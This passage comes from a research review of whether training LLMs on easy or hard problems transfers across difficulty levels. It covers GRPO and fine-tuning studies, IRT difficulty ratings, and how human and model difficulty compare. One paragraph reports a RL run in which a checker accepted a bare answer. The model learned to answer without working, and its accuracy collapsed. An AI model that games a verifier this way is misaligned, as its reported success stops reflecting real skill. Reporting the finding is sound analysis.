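Pikus and colleagues trace the advantage of hard problems to the rule that a model learns nothing from GRPO when all its attempts at a problem score the same. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two attempts succeed, the group average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight succeed, the average is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. (The formula that Pikus and colleagues give leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

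They tracked the share of updates in which the eight attempts had mixed results, which they call the learnable percentage. These are the figures for GSM8K:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.7% | 24.5% | 19.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% | 18.9% | 18.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 | 6.6% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9% | 42.0% | 39.3% | 55.2% |

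When trained on the easiest problems, Qwen3-4B had something to learn from in fewer than one in 25 updates. Across all models and selections, the learnable percentage explained about two-thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66). It can't be the whole explanation, because for both Qwen3 models and Phi-4, the random tenth had a lower learnable percentage than the middle tenth and still produced a gain 3 to 11 points larger. Perhaps variety in the training problems matters too.

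The argument also doesn't favour hard problems as such, because a problem that the model almost never solves is as useless to GRPO as one that it almost always solves. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts give mixed results is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% when p is one half and 34% when p is either 5% or 95%. But training raises pass rates, so a hard problem can move into the useful middle range as the model improves, whereas an easy one can only move towards 100%. Hard problems therefore have an advantage, provided that the model starts to solve them fairly soon.

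Studies with harder problems support this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) covers GRPO on the competition problems in MATH, again with eight attempts per problem. Problems counted as easy if the untrained model solved them in all eight attempts, hard if it solved them in none, and medium otherwise. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks.

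| Model | No training | All problems | Easy only | Medium only | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 21.3 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

Training on hard problems gave the worst results for all three models, and for two of them it was worse than no training. Training on medium problems worked best, but GRPO did not help the DeepSeek model whichever problems it trained on.

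The hardest tenth of GSM8K was probably not much different by this definition. Qwen3-4B had a pass rate below 25% on about 41% of a sample of 1,000 training problems, so most of the hardest tenth must have been problems that it failed on all five attempts. But a third of its updates on them gave mixed results, so it could sometimes solve them. GSM8K is grade-school arithmetic, so many of the failures on MATH must have been harder to overcome.

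Two other RL studies had mixed results. *SwS* (2025) added 40,000 synthetic problems of a single difficulty to the training set of a model built on Qwen2.5-7B. Simple problems gave the fastest early improvement but then stopped helping, while the hardest gave the longest-lasting gains. In *QuestA* (2025), GRPO on about 4,000 hard problems worked but was slow because successes were rare.

### How far the Pikus result stretches

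The fourth model that Pikus and colleagues trained, Llama-3.1-8B, gained almost as much on GSM8K from the easiest tenth of the data (36.5 points) as from the hardest tenth (40.3 points). They had reasonably expected a smaller gap, because the model started out much weaker at GSM8K and even its easiest problems produced mixed results in a fifth of updates. The advice to train on the hardest problems therefore applies to models that already do fairly well on a benchmark, and the choice of problems matters little for weaker models.

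They also claim that training on hard problems helps on much harder ones. They tested the Qwen3-4B models on AIME 2025-I, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians, and counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right. The untrained model solved five questions (33.3%), the model trained on hard problems solved six (40.0%), and the one trained on medium-difficulty problems solved four (26.7%). A one-question difference could easily be luck, so I put no weight on it in either direction.

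The GSM8K gains are also oddly large. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so its accuracy before training was at most 60.6%. Yet *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an older model about a fifth of the size, scored 83.0% on GSM8K before GRPO training and gained only 4 points from GRPO on the full training set. The Qwen3 and Phi-4 models may have started low because they often failed to finish an answer in the form that the checker accepted. Training would then have fixed a habit that affects questions of every difficulty. If this guess is right, some of the apparent transfer did not come from better mathematics.

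Pikus and colleagues scored every model on the full test set, not separately by difficulty tier, so the effect on easier questions can only partly be inferred. The hardest tenth of the test questions can contribute at most 10 points to a gain on the whole set, so Qwen3-4B's 34-point gain must come mostly from questions outside that tenth. But those questions may not be easy. Qwen3-4B was failing most of its attempts on about 41% of the training problems, so it could have gained its 34 points almost entirely on similar test problems, without improving on the ones it usually got right.

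### Testing hard-trained models on easier questions

A few experiments score the easier questions separately. The clearest RL example comes from Xi and colleagues, who found that on WebShop, GRPO on hard shopping tasks improved performance on easy ones as much as training on easy tasks did.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on mathematics. They trained five copies of a Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, each on one of MATH's five difficulty levels, and scored every copy on all five. They report that copies trained on harder levels did well on easier ones, while copies trained on easier levels did poorly on harder ones. They call this "downward compatibility". In a follow-up with equal numbers of test problems from each level, the copies trained on levels 4 and 5 had the best overall accuracy.

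There are reasons for caution about both results. In the first experiment, the five copies had nearly identical average scores, so if the hard-trained copies did better on the hard levels, the easy-trained copies must have done better elsewhere, presumably on the easier levels. That would be a small advantage for training at the same difficulty as the test. The first experiment also used the training problems as the test, so each copy had already practised on one of the five levels. In the follow-up, the researchers kept whichever saved version of each copy did best on the test set, which tends to inflate the scores. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 68.8% of MATH without the extra training, and presumably more of its easiest levels, so a high score on those levels after hard training may partly reflect skill the model already had.

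The one-question experiments in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* show how training on hard problems can harm a model. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem, then tested it on 500 MATH problems. They ran this experiment separately for ten easy, ten medium and ten hard training problems. None of the resulting models solved any of the hard test problems, so every change in the score came from the easy and medium ones.

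The untrained model scored 64.0%. Training on any one of the ten easy or ten medium problems raised that score. Of the ten hard problems, four raised it, one left it unchanged and five lowered it, in the worst case to 48.0%. The best hard problem raised the score to 71.4%, close to the best medium one, but that problem was probably not very hard, because the model already solved it in 43% of attempts when training began.

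The researchers traced one of the harmful cases to a geometry problem with the answer 40. The model had written "40" with no working, the checker accepted it, and GRPO reinforced answering without working. Over 58 updates the average response shrank from 511 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 46, and accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. A rare success on a hard problem is more likely to be a fluke than a success on an easy one, but GRPO rewards it anyway. Training on a single repeated problem is an extreme test, and a larger training set would presumably average out some of these flukes, but the hard-only results on the full MATH training set point the same way.

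### Hard data without reinforcement learning

The argument about mixed results doesn't apply to imitation. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) has a good test of hard-to-easy transfer by SFT. It uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. The puzzles get harder with more characters. The best ordinary models of the time solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones.

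Fine-tuning Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles of one size improved their accuracy on other sizes in most combinations, whether the test puzzles were larger or smaller. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved about 90% of four- and five-person puzzles. Eight-person puzzles were still difficult for it. A version trained only on the answers, without worked reasoning, solved 52% of them.

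The exception was two-person puzzles, the easiest size. On these, the GPT-4o-mini trained on worked reasoning sometimes got stuck listing assumptions and contradictions and never reached a conclusion. Llama3-8B also lost accuracy on them when it trained for too long. So training on many hard puzzles helped reliably with moderately easy puzzles but less reliably with the simplest, which needed hardly any of the long procedure the model had learned.

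In *Take the Bull by the Horns*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) got slightly better results with small OPT models by skipping the quarter of each batch with the highest loss and training on the next quarter. When they sorted ordinary web text by loss, the highest-loss passages were often junk, such as a list of academic references, which is hard to predict but teaches little. These results count against the idea, which people sometimes cite in favor of hard data, that training should focus on the text a model predicts worst.

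This mistake did more harm when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions. On one instruction dataset, the average benchmark score was 63.2 after training on everything, 61.2 after training only on the highest-loss examples, and 60.5 after training only on the lowest-loss examples. Their own method, which keeps every example but gives more weight to those with higher loss, scored 63.4. These differences are small, and the benchmarks were general, without difficulty tiers. The study is a useful warning that high loss can mean noise instead of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether hard data helps with easy questions.

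How well training on hard data carries over to easier questions probably depends on the task. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) studies models trained on progressively harder levels and examines how the hardest level affects performance on the earlier ones. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept improving performance on easier ones, so the model needed no further practice on them. In grade-school-style maths and in programming, the effect was much weaker, and the model had to keep revisiting easier questions. This may be because every Sudoku uses the same few rules, so a hard puzzle exercises nearly everything an easy one needs. A hard programming task may share little with an easy one beyond the language. On ordinary benchmarks, where hard questions don't necessarily require the skills that easy ones do,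 Kordi and colleagues found that hard-to-easy transfer shrank as the gap in difficulty grew.

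## The case that transfer fades with distance in difficulty

Most of the studies behind the other two positions sorted questions into two or three difficulty groups. That can show whether easy or hard examples work better, but not how the benefit changes as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grows. Ding and colleagues in 2024 and Kordi and colleagues in 2025 divided their benchmarks into more tiers. Both trained by SFT and found that training on one tier helped most on questions of about the same difficulty.

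### Difficulty ratings from contests, code and chess

Ding and colleagues mainly wanted a benchmark in which every problem has a numerical difficulty rating, and they describe their transfer experiments as preliminary. The benchmark, Easy2Hard-Bench, combines six sets of problems. Three are new and come from American maths contests, the programming site Codeforces and the chess site Lichess, where many people attempt the same problems. The other three are existing benchmarks, whose problems they rated from language models' answers on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

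| Set | Problems | Whose results determine difficulty | Rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | 3,975 | Contestants | IRT |
| Codeforces | 7,663 | Programmers | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess | 76,763 | Chess players | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Language models | IRT |
| ARC | 1,172 | Language models | IRT |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | Language models | IRT |

For the IRT ratings they added one term to the Rasch model, to allow for guessing:

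P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer, about 0.2 on a question with five options. A contestant whose ability equals the question's difficulty then has a 60% chance of getting it right, compared with 50% under the plain Rasch model. A contestant three units weaker has a 24% chance instead of 5%.

The contests attract very different entrants, so a problem that 40% of entrants solve in one contest may be far harder than one that 40% solve in another. To put the problems on one scale, Ding and colleagues assumed that the entrants to a given contest are equally able from year to year, and they used a public rating of the contests themselves. The results look sensible. A question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes is rated 0.13 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. A Harvard-MIT tournament question, rated 0.78, asks how many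 distinct integers a 16 × 16 table can hold if no row or column has more than four. However, many contestants chose from a list of options, which Ding and colleagues removed before giving the problems to models, so a problem that people could solve by elimination may be harder for a model than its rating implies.

Glicko-2 is a descendant of the Elo system, which ranks chess players. It suits Codeforces and Lichess because their users improve over time, and it treats each attempt as a game between a person and a problem. The person's chance of winning is

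E = 1 / (1 + e^−g(person's rating − problem's rating))

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the opponent's rating becomes less certain. When g is 1 this is the Rasch formula. When g is 0.5, a person rated one unit above a problem solves it 62% of the time instead of 73%. After a series of games, the system moves each rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. A puzzle that weak players keep solving therefore drops quickly, while a puzzle that only strong players solve hardly moves. Lichess already rates its puzzles this way, and Ding and colleagues took over those ratings. For Codeforces they calculated their own and compared them with the site's difficulty labels.

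The difficulty ratings for GSM8K, ARC and WinoGrande come from a subset of the leaderboard's models, chosen because its ranking of the questions came closest to the judgments of human volunteers. Even these model-based ratings therefore lean towards human ideas of difficulty.

Six leading models of early 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, attempted the problems as a test of the ratings. Their accuracy generally fell as the rated difficulty rose. Chess was a partial exception, because Claude 3 Opus did better on some harder puzzles than on easier ones.

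### The ridge

Ding and colleagues ran transfer experiments on three of the six sets. For contest maths and GSM8K, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. For chess, they used a version of GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019. This version had been retrained on real chess games, with a vocabulary of chess moves instead of word fragments.

On each set, the seven single-tier copies and the mixed-difficulty copy all trained on the same number of problems. The 1,000 contest problems set aside for training were too few to split seven ways, so the researchers trained on the 2,975 test problems and tested on the other 1,000. That allowed up to 425 contest problems per tier, while a chess tier could hold more than 10,000 puzzles.

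They scored each copy by its advantage over the copy that had trained on a mixture:

advantage = accuracy after training on one tier − accuracy after training on mixed difficulties

Both accuracies are for the same test difficulty. Training can improve a model even when its advantage is negative. Suppose an untrained model solves 40% of the hardest problems, a copy trained on the easiest tier solves 55%, and a copy trained on mixed difficulties solves 60%. The easy-trained copy's advantage is 55 − 60 = −5 points, even though training on easy problems raised its accuracy by 15 points.

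When they plotted these values as a contour map, with training difficulty on one axis and test difficulty on the other, the highest values lay along the diagonal, a pattern they call a "generalization ridge". For example, a copy trained on medium problems tended to do best relative to the mixed copy on medium problems. The subtraction can't have created this pattern by itself, because for any given test difficulty it takes the same number away from all seven copies and so doesn't change which of them did best.

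On GSM8K, the advantage of matching training difficulty to test difficulty shrank as the training problems became harder. On both maths datasets, the models trained on hard problems did much worse than the model trained on a mix of difficulties. This is nearly the opposite of what Pikus and colleagues found on GSM8K with GRPO. Ding and colleagues suggest that SFT is a poor way to get a large model to generalise from complex problems.

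A more specific explanation is that the solutions to the hard contest problems gave GPT-3.5-Turbo too little reasoning to learn from. Solutions in the contest set average 31 tokens, which is barely enough for an answer and a line of working. If these solutions were the training targets, a copy trained on the hardest tier was trained mostly on answers it couldn't derive. It could memorise them, but that wouldn't help it solve other problems. This doesn't explain the GSM8K result, because GSM8K has step-by-step solutions.

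In chess, copies trained on one tier kept their advantage over a wider range, including on puzzles that were a good deal easier or harder. Ding and colleagues connect this with the small model and its special vocabulary. But the chess copies probably also had far more data, and every puzzle had a one-move answer, because Ding and colleagues left out longer ones. The most important factor may be that all chess puzzles use the same rules. The same is true of Sudoku and of knights-and-knaves puzzles, on which training also transferred widely, while two contest problems may have only mathematics in common.

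These plots are better evidence that a ridge exists than of its exact shape. Each tier has only one training run, and a whole map depends on a single mixed copy. Ding and colleagues also used a smoothing method to fill in the space between the seven tiers, which makes the contours look more detailed than the data. Both maths results come from one commercial model from 2024, whose weights and earlier training data are not public.

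### Ten tiers rated by thousands of models

Ding and colleagues had tuned their model-based ratings towards human judgment. Kordi and colleagues suspected that human judgment was one reason why earlier studies disagreed, and they left it out altogether. (They report only weak agreement between their ratings and human measures.)

Kordi and colleagues also tried more elaborate versions of IRT than the Rasch model. The most complex one gives each question a chance of being guessed, a ceiling on how often even the best model can get it right, and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If no model solves a question, a very high difficulty and a ceiling of zero fit the record equally well. In practice, the fitting procedure placed such questions in the middle of the difficulty scale, because a ceiling of zero made a high difficulty unnecessary. Adding only a guessing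 term also misplaced some easy questions, so they chose the Rasch model.

Kordi and colleagues' difficulty ranking barely changed when they fitted the Rasch model to a random quarter of the language models. The rank correlation was at least 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. Two Qwen3 models not used in the ratings also did worse on the harder tiers. Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest tiers for wrong answer keys, which can make an easy question look hard, and found few. In GSM8K's hardest tier, five of the roughly 132 questions had a wrong answer key.

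Each of the six benchmarks is divided into ten tiers. MuSR consists of long stories, such as murder mysteries of about a thousand words, with questions that require piecing together clues. The last column of the table below gives the approximate 95% margin of error, based on the tier's size, for a model that answers half the questions in that tier correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models behind the ratings | Questions per tier | Margin of error |
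|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 | ±3 points |
| BBH | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 | ±4 points |
| MATH (Level 5) | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 | ±9 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 | ±9 points |
| ARC | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 | ±9 points |
| MuSR | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 | ±11 points |

The seven models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Fine-tuning each one on each of ten tiers in six benchmarks produced 420 copies. Kordi and colleagues scored each copy by its gain over zero-shot performance. Training loss levelled off in every tier and training accuracy averaged 84%, so the models learned the questions they trained on.

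### Results by benchmark

Kordi and colleagues number the tiers from 0, the easiest, to 9, the hardest, and their main results are for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

On MMLU-Pro, Kordi and colleagues found that training on tier 0 helped with the neighbouring easy tiers, but results dropped quickly on tier 5 and above. They stress this failure of easy-to-hard transfer most, and it has the strongest statistical support because each tier has about 1,200 questions. MMLU-Pro is also the benchmark closest to the MMLU questions on which Hase and colleagues reported nearly complete easy-to-hard transfer. The two results may be compatible because, as Kordi and colleagues acknowledge, Hase and colleagues also saw transfer weaken over large gaps in difficulty.

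Transfer on BBH was clearly asymmetric, and it failed from hard to easy questions. Copies of the model trained on the hardest tiers did worse on easy questions than the untrained model, and gains were negative wherever the test questions were easier than the training questions. If this result is sound, it is strong evidence against the idea that hard questions contain the easy ones. Under that idea, training on hard questions should at worst leave performance on easy ones unchanged.

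On ARC, training on one tier barely changed performance on the others, so there was no appreciable asymmetry. Kordi and colleagues count this as a lack of transfer, but it doesn't contradict the 2024 results on ARC. If no tier helps, easy data is as good as hard data, and there is no gap for SGR to measure. The 14B model may have had little left to learn from a grade-school test. Without scores for training and testing on the same tier, it's hard to tell whether training fails to transfer between tiers or has no effect at all.

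GSM8K gave the most encouraging results, but only for the Qwen2.5 models, which showed moderate transfer between tiers. The Llama models showed none for most tiers. Ding and colleagues had found a ridge on GSM8K with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is compatible with the Qwen result because the two studies use different baselines. Training on one tier can improve a model on every tier compared with no training, yet help less on distant tiers than mixed training does.

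Kordi and colleagues include MATH and MuSR in the same heatmaps of the transfer matrix but don't discuss them separately. They report that, in general, gains were largest next to the diagonal and accuracy eventually fell "below the zero-shot baseline in both directions". They add that training on harder examples often improved performance on hard questions but left performance on easier ones unchanged or worse, citing Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as examples.

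A lack of gain on the easiest tiers is not very informative. Almost every leaderboard model gets these questions right, so a 14B model probably does too, and its score can fall a long way but can hardly rise. Scores on the hardest tiers are also hard to raise, because most of several thousand models got those questions wrong. The stronger evidence therefore comes from cases where training on distant tiers pushed scores below the baseline, since a lack of room for improvement can't explain a drop.

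Kordi and colleagues emphasise that the pattern was consistent across models and conclude that it comes from the data, not the model. The GSM8K results fit this conclusion poorly, because the same data transferred in one model family but not in the other. Kordi and colleagues also expect their findings to hold for larger models. This is as much an extrapolation as Hase's opposite claim, and the largest model in the 2025 study had only 14 billion weights.

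### Small tiers and single runs

Kordi and colleagues originally covered eight benchmarks but dropped two from the main results. These were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and GPQA-Extended, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each had fewer than 550 questions and so fewer than 55 per tier. The models showed no meaningful sign of learning from so few examples, and the results formed no consistent pattern.

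This was reasonable, but some of the benchmarks they kept may also be too small. There is no obvious reason why 54 questions should be too few and 76 enough, and a gain of four points on MuSR is only three questions, so the MuSR results deserve little weight. ARC, GSM8K and MATH are only slightly larger, with 117 to 132 questions per tier. Small training sets can still work, since the Qwen models improved on GSM8K. But an absence of transfer from 117 questions is weaker evidence about difficulty than an absence of transfer from 1,200.

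The margins of error in the table apply to a single accuracy figure. A gain compares two models on the same questions, which usually makes it somewhat more precise, but it also includes random variation between training runs. Kordi and colleagues report only one random seed, so their results don't show how large that variation is. The overall pattern probably isn't due to chance, which is unlikely to produce a band of gains near the diagonal in one model after another, but any single cell is weak evidence.

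All the problems in the MATH experiment come from Level 5, so even its "easy" tiers are harder than the levels 1 to 3 that Sun and colleagues counted as easy. The experiment therefore can't test Sun's result, which Kordi and colleagues dispute.

### The answers that the models learned to imitate

SFT teaches the form of an answer along with its content, so a drop below the baseline might not be caused by difficulty. Kordi and colleagues saw this on MATH, where fine-tuning on the benchmark's own final answers or worked solutions made every model significantly worse than before training.

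They dealt with this by sampling 16 responses to each problem from Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B and replacing the official solution with a correct response wherever there was one. They then sampled 32 more with examples in the prompt and did the same. Each model family trained on solutions in its own style.

This probably made the MATH tiers differ in more than difficulty. A model solves easy problems more often than hard ones, so the easy tiers should contain mostly sampled solutions, while the hard tiers keep more of the official solutions that had made every model worse. Writing style could therefore partly explain the poor results from hard training on MATH. The easy tiers have a different problem for Qwen2.5-14B, because they consist largely of its own correct answers, and a model has little to learn from copying what it already does.

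Kordi and colleagues did not replace the answers to the other benchmarks. Their examples give a bare letter as the answer to an ARC or MMLU-Pro question, and a short calculation as the answer to a GSM8K problem. Training on bare letters could teach a model to stop reasoning before it answers, but this would matter only on tests where the model writes out its reasoning. Ding and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard scores ARC by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, so the model writes no reasoning before or after training. Kordi and colleagues used the standard protocols of the same testing software, so lost reasoning probably doesn't explain most of their multiple-choice results.

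More generally, if every tier of a benchmark uses the same answer format, learning that format should do about the same damage whichever tier the model trains on. The format could therefore lower scores across the whole matrix, but it wouldn't explain gains near the diagonal and losses far from it.

BBH may not meet that condition, because it combines tasks with different kinds of answer. Kordi and colleagues' example from tier 0 asks for the value of "( not True ) and True and False", and the answer is "False". The answer to their example from tier 9 is the letter B. Two examples prove little, but if the easy tiers contain more true-or-false questions and the hard tiers contain more lettered options, a copy trained on hard BBH questions is trained to answer with letters and then tested on questions that require words. That might account for some of the losses on easy questions.

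Another possibility is that the hardest questions teach a bad habit. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so if most models get such a question wrong, they must be drawn to the wrong answer. Training on a tier full of these questions pushes the model away from the answer that looks right to it, which on easy questions is the correct one. Kordi and colleagues did not test this, which would require comparing the model's wrong answers before and after training.

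A third explanation, which doesn't involve the answers, is that adjusting every weight over five passes through as few as 76 questions may disturb skills the model already had. The in-context examples and linear probes that Hase and colleagues mostly used don't disturb those skills. A copy trained on a random mixture of tiers would have shown how much damage this kind of training does regardless of difficulty. Ding and colleagues had such a copy but didn't subtract the untrained model's score, so neither study can separate this damage from the effect of difficulty.

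The limit on answer length may have affected results on the two maths benchmarks. Kordi and colleagues stopped each model after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Chat models often write more than that on a competition problem, and a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. Models trained on short GSM8K solutions could therefore have improved on every tier just by learning to finish in time. This might partly explain the Qwen models' moderate transfer on GSM8K, but it doesn't explain why the Llama models didn't benefit in the same way.

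### Distance in difficulty or distance in subject

The most serious problem in interpreting these results is that the tiers may differ in subject as well as in difficulty. Kordi and colleagues ranked all the questions in a benchmark together and split them into ten tiers without balancing the tiers by topic. MMLU-Pro covers subjects from the humanities to engineering. If models find law harder than biology, for example, the easy tiers will contain more biology and the hard tiers more law. A model trained on tier 0 and tested on tier 9 would then have to transfer from one subject to another, and if it failed, it would seem to have failed to transfer from easy to hard. Neighbouring tiers would have a similar mix of subjects, so gains would be largest when the training and test tiers were close together.

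This could happen in BBH even if the tasks were equally difficult to reason about, because the plain Rasch model doesn't account for guessing. Guessing gets a true-or-false question right 50% of the time, but a question about tracking seven objects as people swap them only about 14% of the time. With thousands of mediocre models answering, the true-or-false questions will therefore look easier and fall into lower tiers. Kordi and colleagues had good reasons for leaving out a guessing term, but without it the tiers partly reflect question type.

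The Rasch model also describes each language model with a single ability score. That is a fair approximation for a set of similar problems, such as GSM8K. On a mixed collection like BBH, a model that is good at logic and bad at language can get the same score as a model with the opposite strengths.

The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation fairly well, though it doesn't prove it. Transfer was widest where all the questions require similar skills, as in Ding's chess puzzles and, for the Qwen models, in GSM8K. It was narrow or negative in the broad collections. Ding's contest problems also cover several branches of mathematics, and their ridge was narrower than the one in chess. But Ding and colleagues also found a ridge on GSM8K, where differences in subject should be small, so difficulty probably matters in its own right. A cleaner test would use tiers with the same proportion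 of each subject or task and measure how much of the ridge remained.

Memorisation could make the difficulty tiers even less distinct. Kordi and colleagues concede that their models may have seen the test questions in pretraining, and they hope that comparing tiers reduces the problem. But the leaderboard models may also have seen the questions, and if many of them had memorised one, it would rank as easy no matter how much reasoning it required.

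### What Kordi and colleagues recommend

In a study published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Kordi and colleagues argue that developers should include a range of difficulties in both training and test data. They recognise that the advice about training goes a little beyond their experiments, because they trained every copy on a single tier. They leave to later work whether mixtures of tiers, or an easy-to-hard sequence based on IRT, would transfer better. Ding's results support the advice more directly, at least for maths, because the copies trained on hard problems did worse than the copy trained on a mixture.

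They warn against relying on very hard exams such as AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions from many fields. Their own evidence, such as the BBH result, comes from models trained only on hard questions. Commercial models train on an enormous mixture, so it is less clear that they have the same problem. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo makes mistakes on easy questions, which is better evidence for the warning.

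Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated transfer, for three possible reasons. First, their own six benchmarks cover a wider range of skills, which is a fair point against Sun and colleagues but less so against Hase and colleagues, who used four datasets of different kinds. Second, ten tiers allow much larger difficulty gaps between training and test questions than two or three. Third, earlier researchers mostly measured difficulty for people, so their "hard" tiers may have included many questions that models find easy. They don't list the training method as a reason, although Pikus and colleagues used GRPO.

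## Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Kordi and colleagues suspect that earlier studies disagree partly because most of them sorted questions by how hard people find them. The questions that models most often get wrong may include some that a child could answer. If so, each human-sorted difficulty level contains both easy and hard questions for the model. The "easy" and "hard" training sets would then be similar in difficulty for the model, and training on either would give similar results. That would look like strong transfer even if training on questions that are easy for the model did nothing to improve its answers to hard ones.

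### How overlapping tiers can imitate transfer

A benchmark might have 100 questions, 50 of them easy for a certain model and 50 hard for it. If teachers who know nothing about the model sort the questions into an easy half and a hard half, and their labels match the model's difficulties 60% of the time, their easy half contains 30 questions that are easy for the model and 20 that are hard for it. Their hard half contains 20 that are easy for the model and 30 that are hard.

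Now suppose that there is no transfer between the two kinds. Training only on model-easy questions raises accuracy on other model-easy questions by 10 points and does nothing for model-hard ones, and the reverse holds for training only on model-hard questions. A mixed training set improves accuracy on each kind in proportion to its share of the set. Training on the teachers' easy half then adds 6 points on model-easy questions and 4 on model-hard ones, while training on their hard half adds 4 points on model-easy questions and 6 on model-hard ones.

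The test set consists of new questions that the teachers call hard, of which 40% are model-easy and 60% model-hard:

gain from easy training = 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 points

gain from hard training = 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2 points

The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) is 4.8 / 5.2, or 92%. An experimenter would conclude that easy data is nearly as good as hard data, although in this invented world easy data teaches nothing about hard questions. The size of the illusion depends on how well the teachers' labels match the model:

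| Share of teachers' labels that match the model | SGR on the teachers' hard questions |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% |

So the argument only works if human labels are a poor guide to what models get wrong.

### Comparing the two rankings

Kordi and colleagues compared their IRT ranking with several human-based measures of difficulty using the Spearman rank correlation. A correlation of 0 means that two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The table shows the three highest and some of the lowest.

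| Benchmark | Human-based measure | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (Level 5) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH (Level 5) | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Answer length | −0.13 |
| GPQA-Extended | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

The number of reasoning steps predicts fairly well which GSM8K problems models get wrong, but it does not predict their errors on MATH. School grade was also a poor predictor, with weak positive correlations on ARC and correlations of about zero on MMLU-Pro.

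Human and model difficulty rankings can differ widely on individual questions. In a third-grade ARC question, a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer is that the ball speeds up, but Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got this wrong, and the question is in the hardest IRT tier. One wrong option is that the ball keeps the same speed and direction, which models may choose because it resembles Newton's first law. Conversely, a postgraduate question about "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering", a way of depositing thin films, is in the easiest tier of GPQA-Extended. Few people know the term, but one option describes short, intense plasma pulses, which is almost a paraphrase of the name.

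These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the "human" measures, such as word count, are poor evidence of how hard people find the questions. Word count is computed without anyone attempting them. Hase and colleagues found that human measures agree only weakly with each other, so a weak correlation between answer length and IRT may mean only that answer length is a bad measure of difficulty for both people and models. The MATH figures also cover only Level 5 problems, which removes most of the range over which people and models might have agreed.

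Results from real exams avoid the first problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, with difficulty ratings based on students' answers. More than 300 students had tried each medical question. More than 20 models estimated how hard each question was for students. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real ratings, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. Li and colleagues also used the Rasch model to calculate difficulty from the models' own right and wrong answers. These difficulties matched the students' even less well than the models' direct estimates did.

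However, strong models get many of these exam questions right, which leaves few errors to rank the questions by. That would lower the correlation even if models and students found the same questions hard. Kordi and colleagues used thousands of models, many of them weak, so this is less of a problem for their ranking.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a finer measure, the probability a model gives the correct answer. The correlation between this probability and the share of test-takers who answered correctly was highest on intermediate English reading questions, where it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On some other sets of questions, models tended to give the correct answer a higher probability when the question was harder for people.

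### Asking people to compare questions

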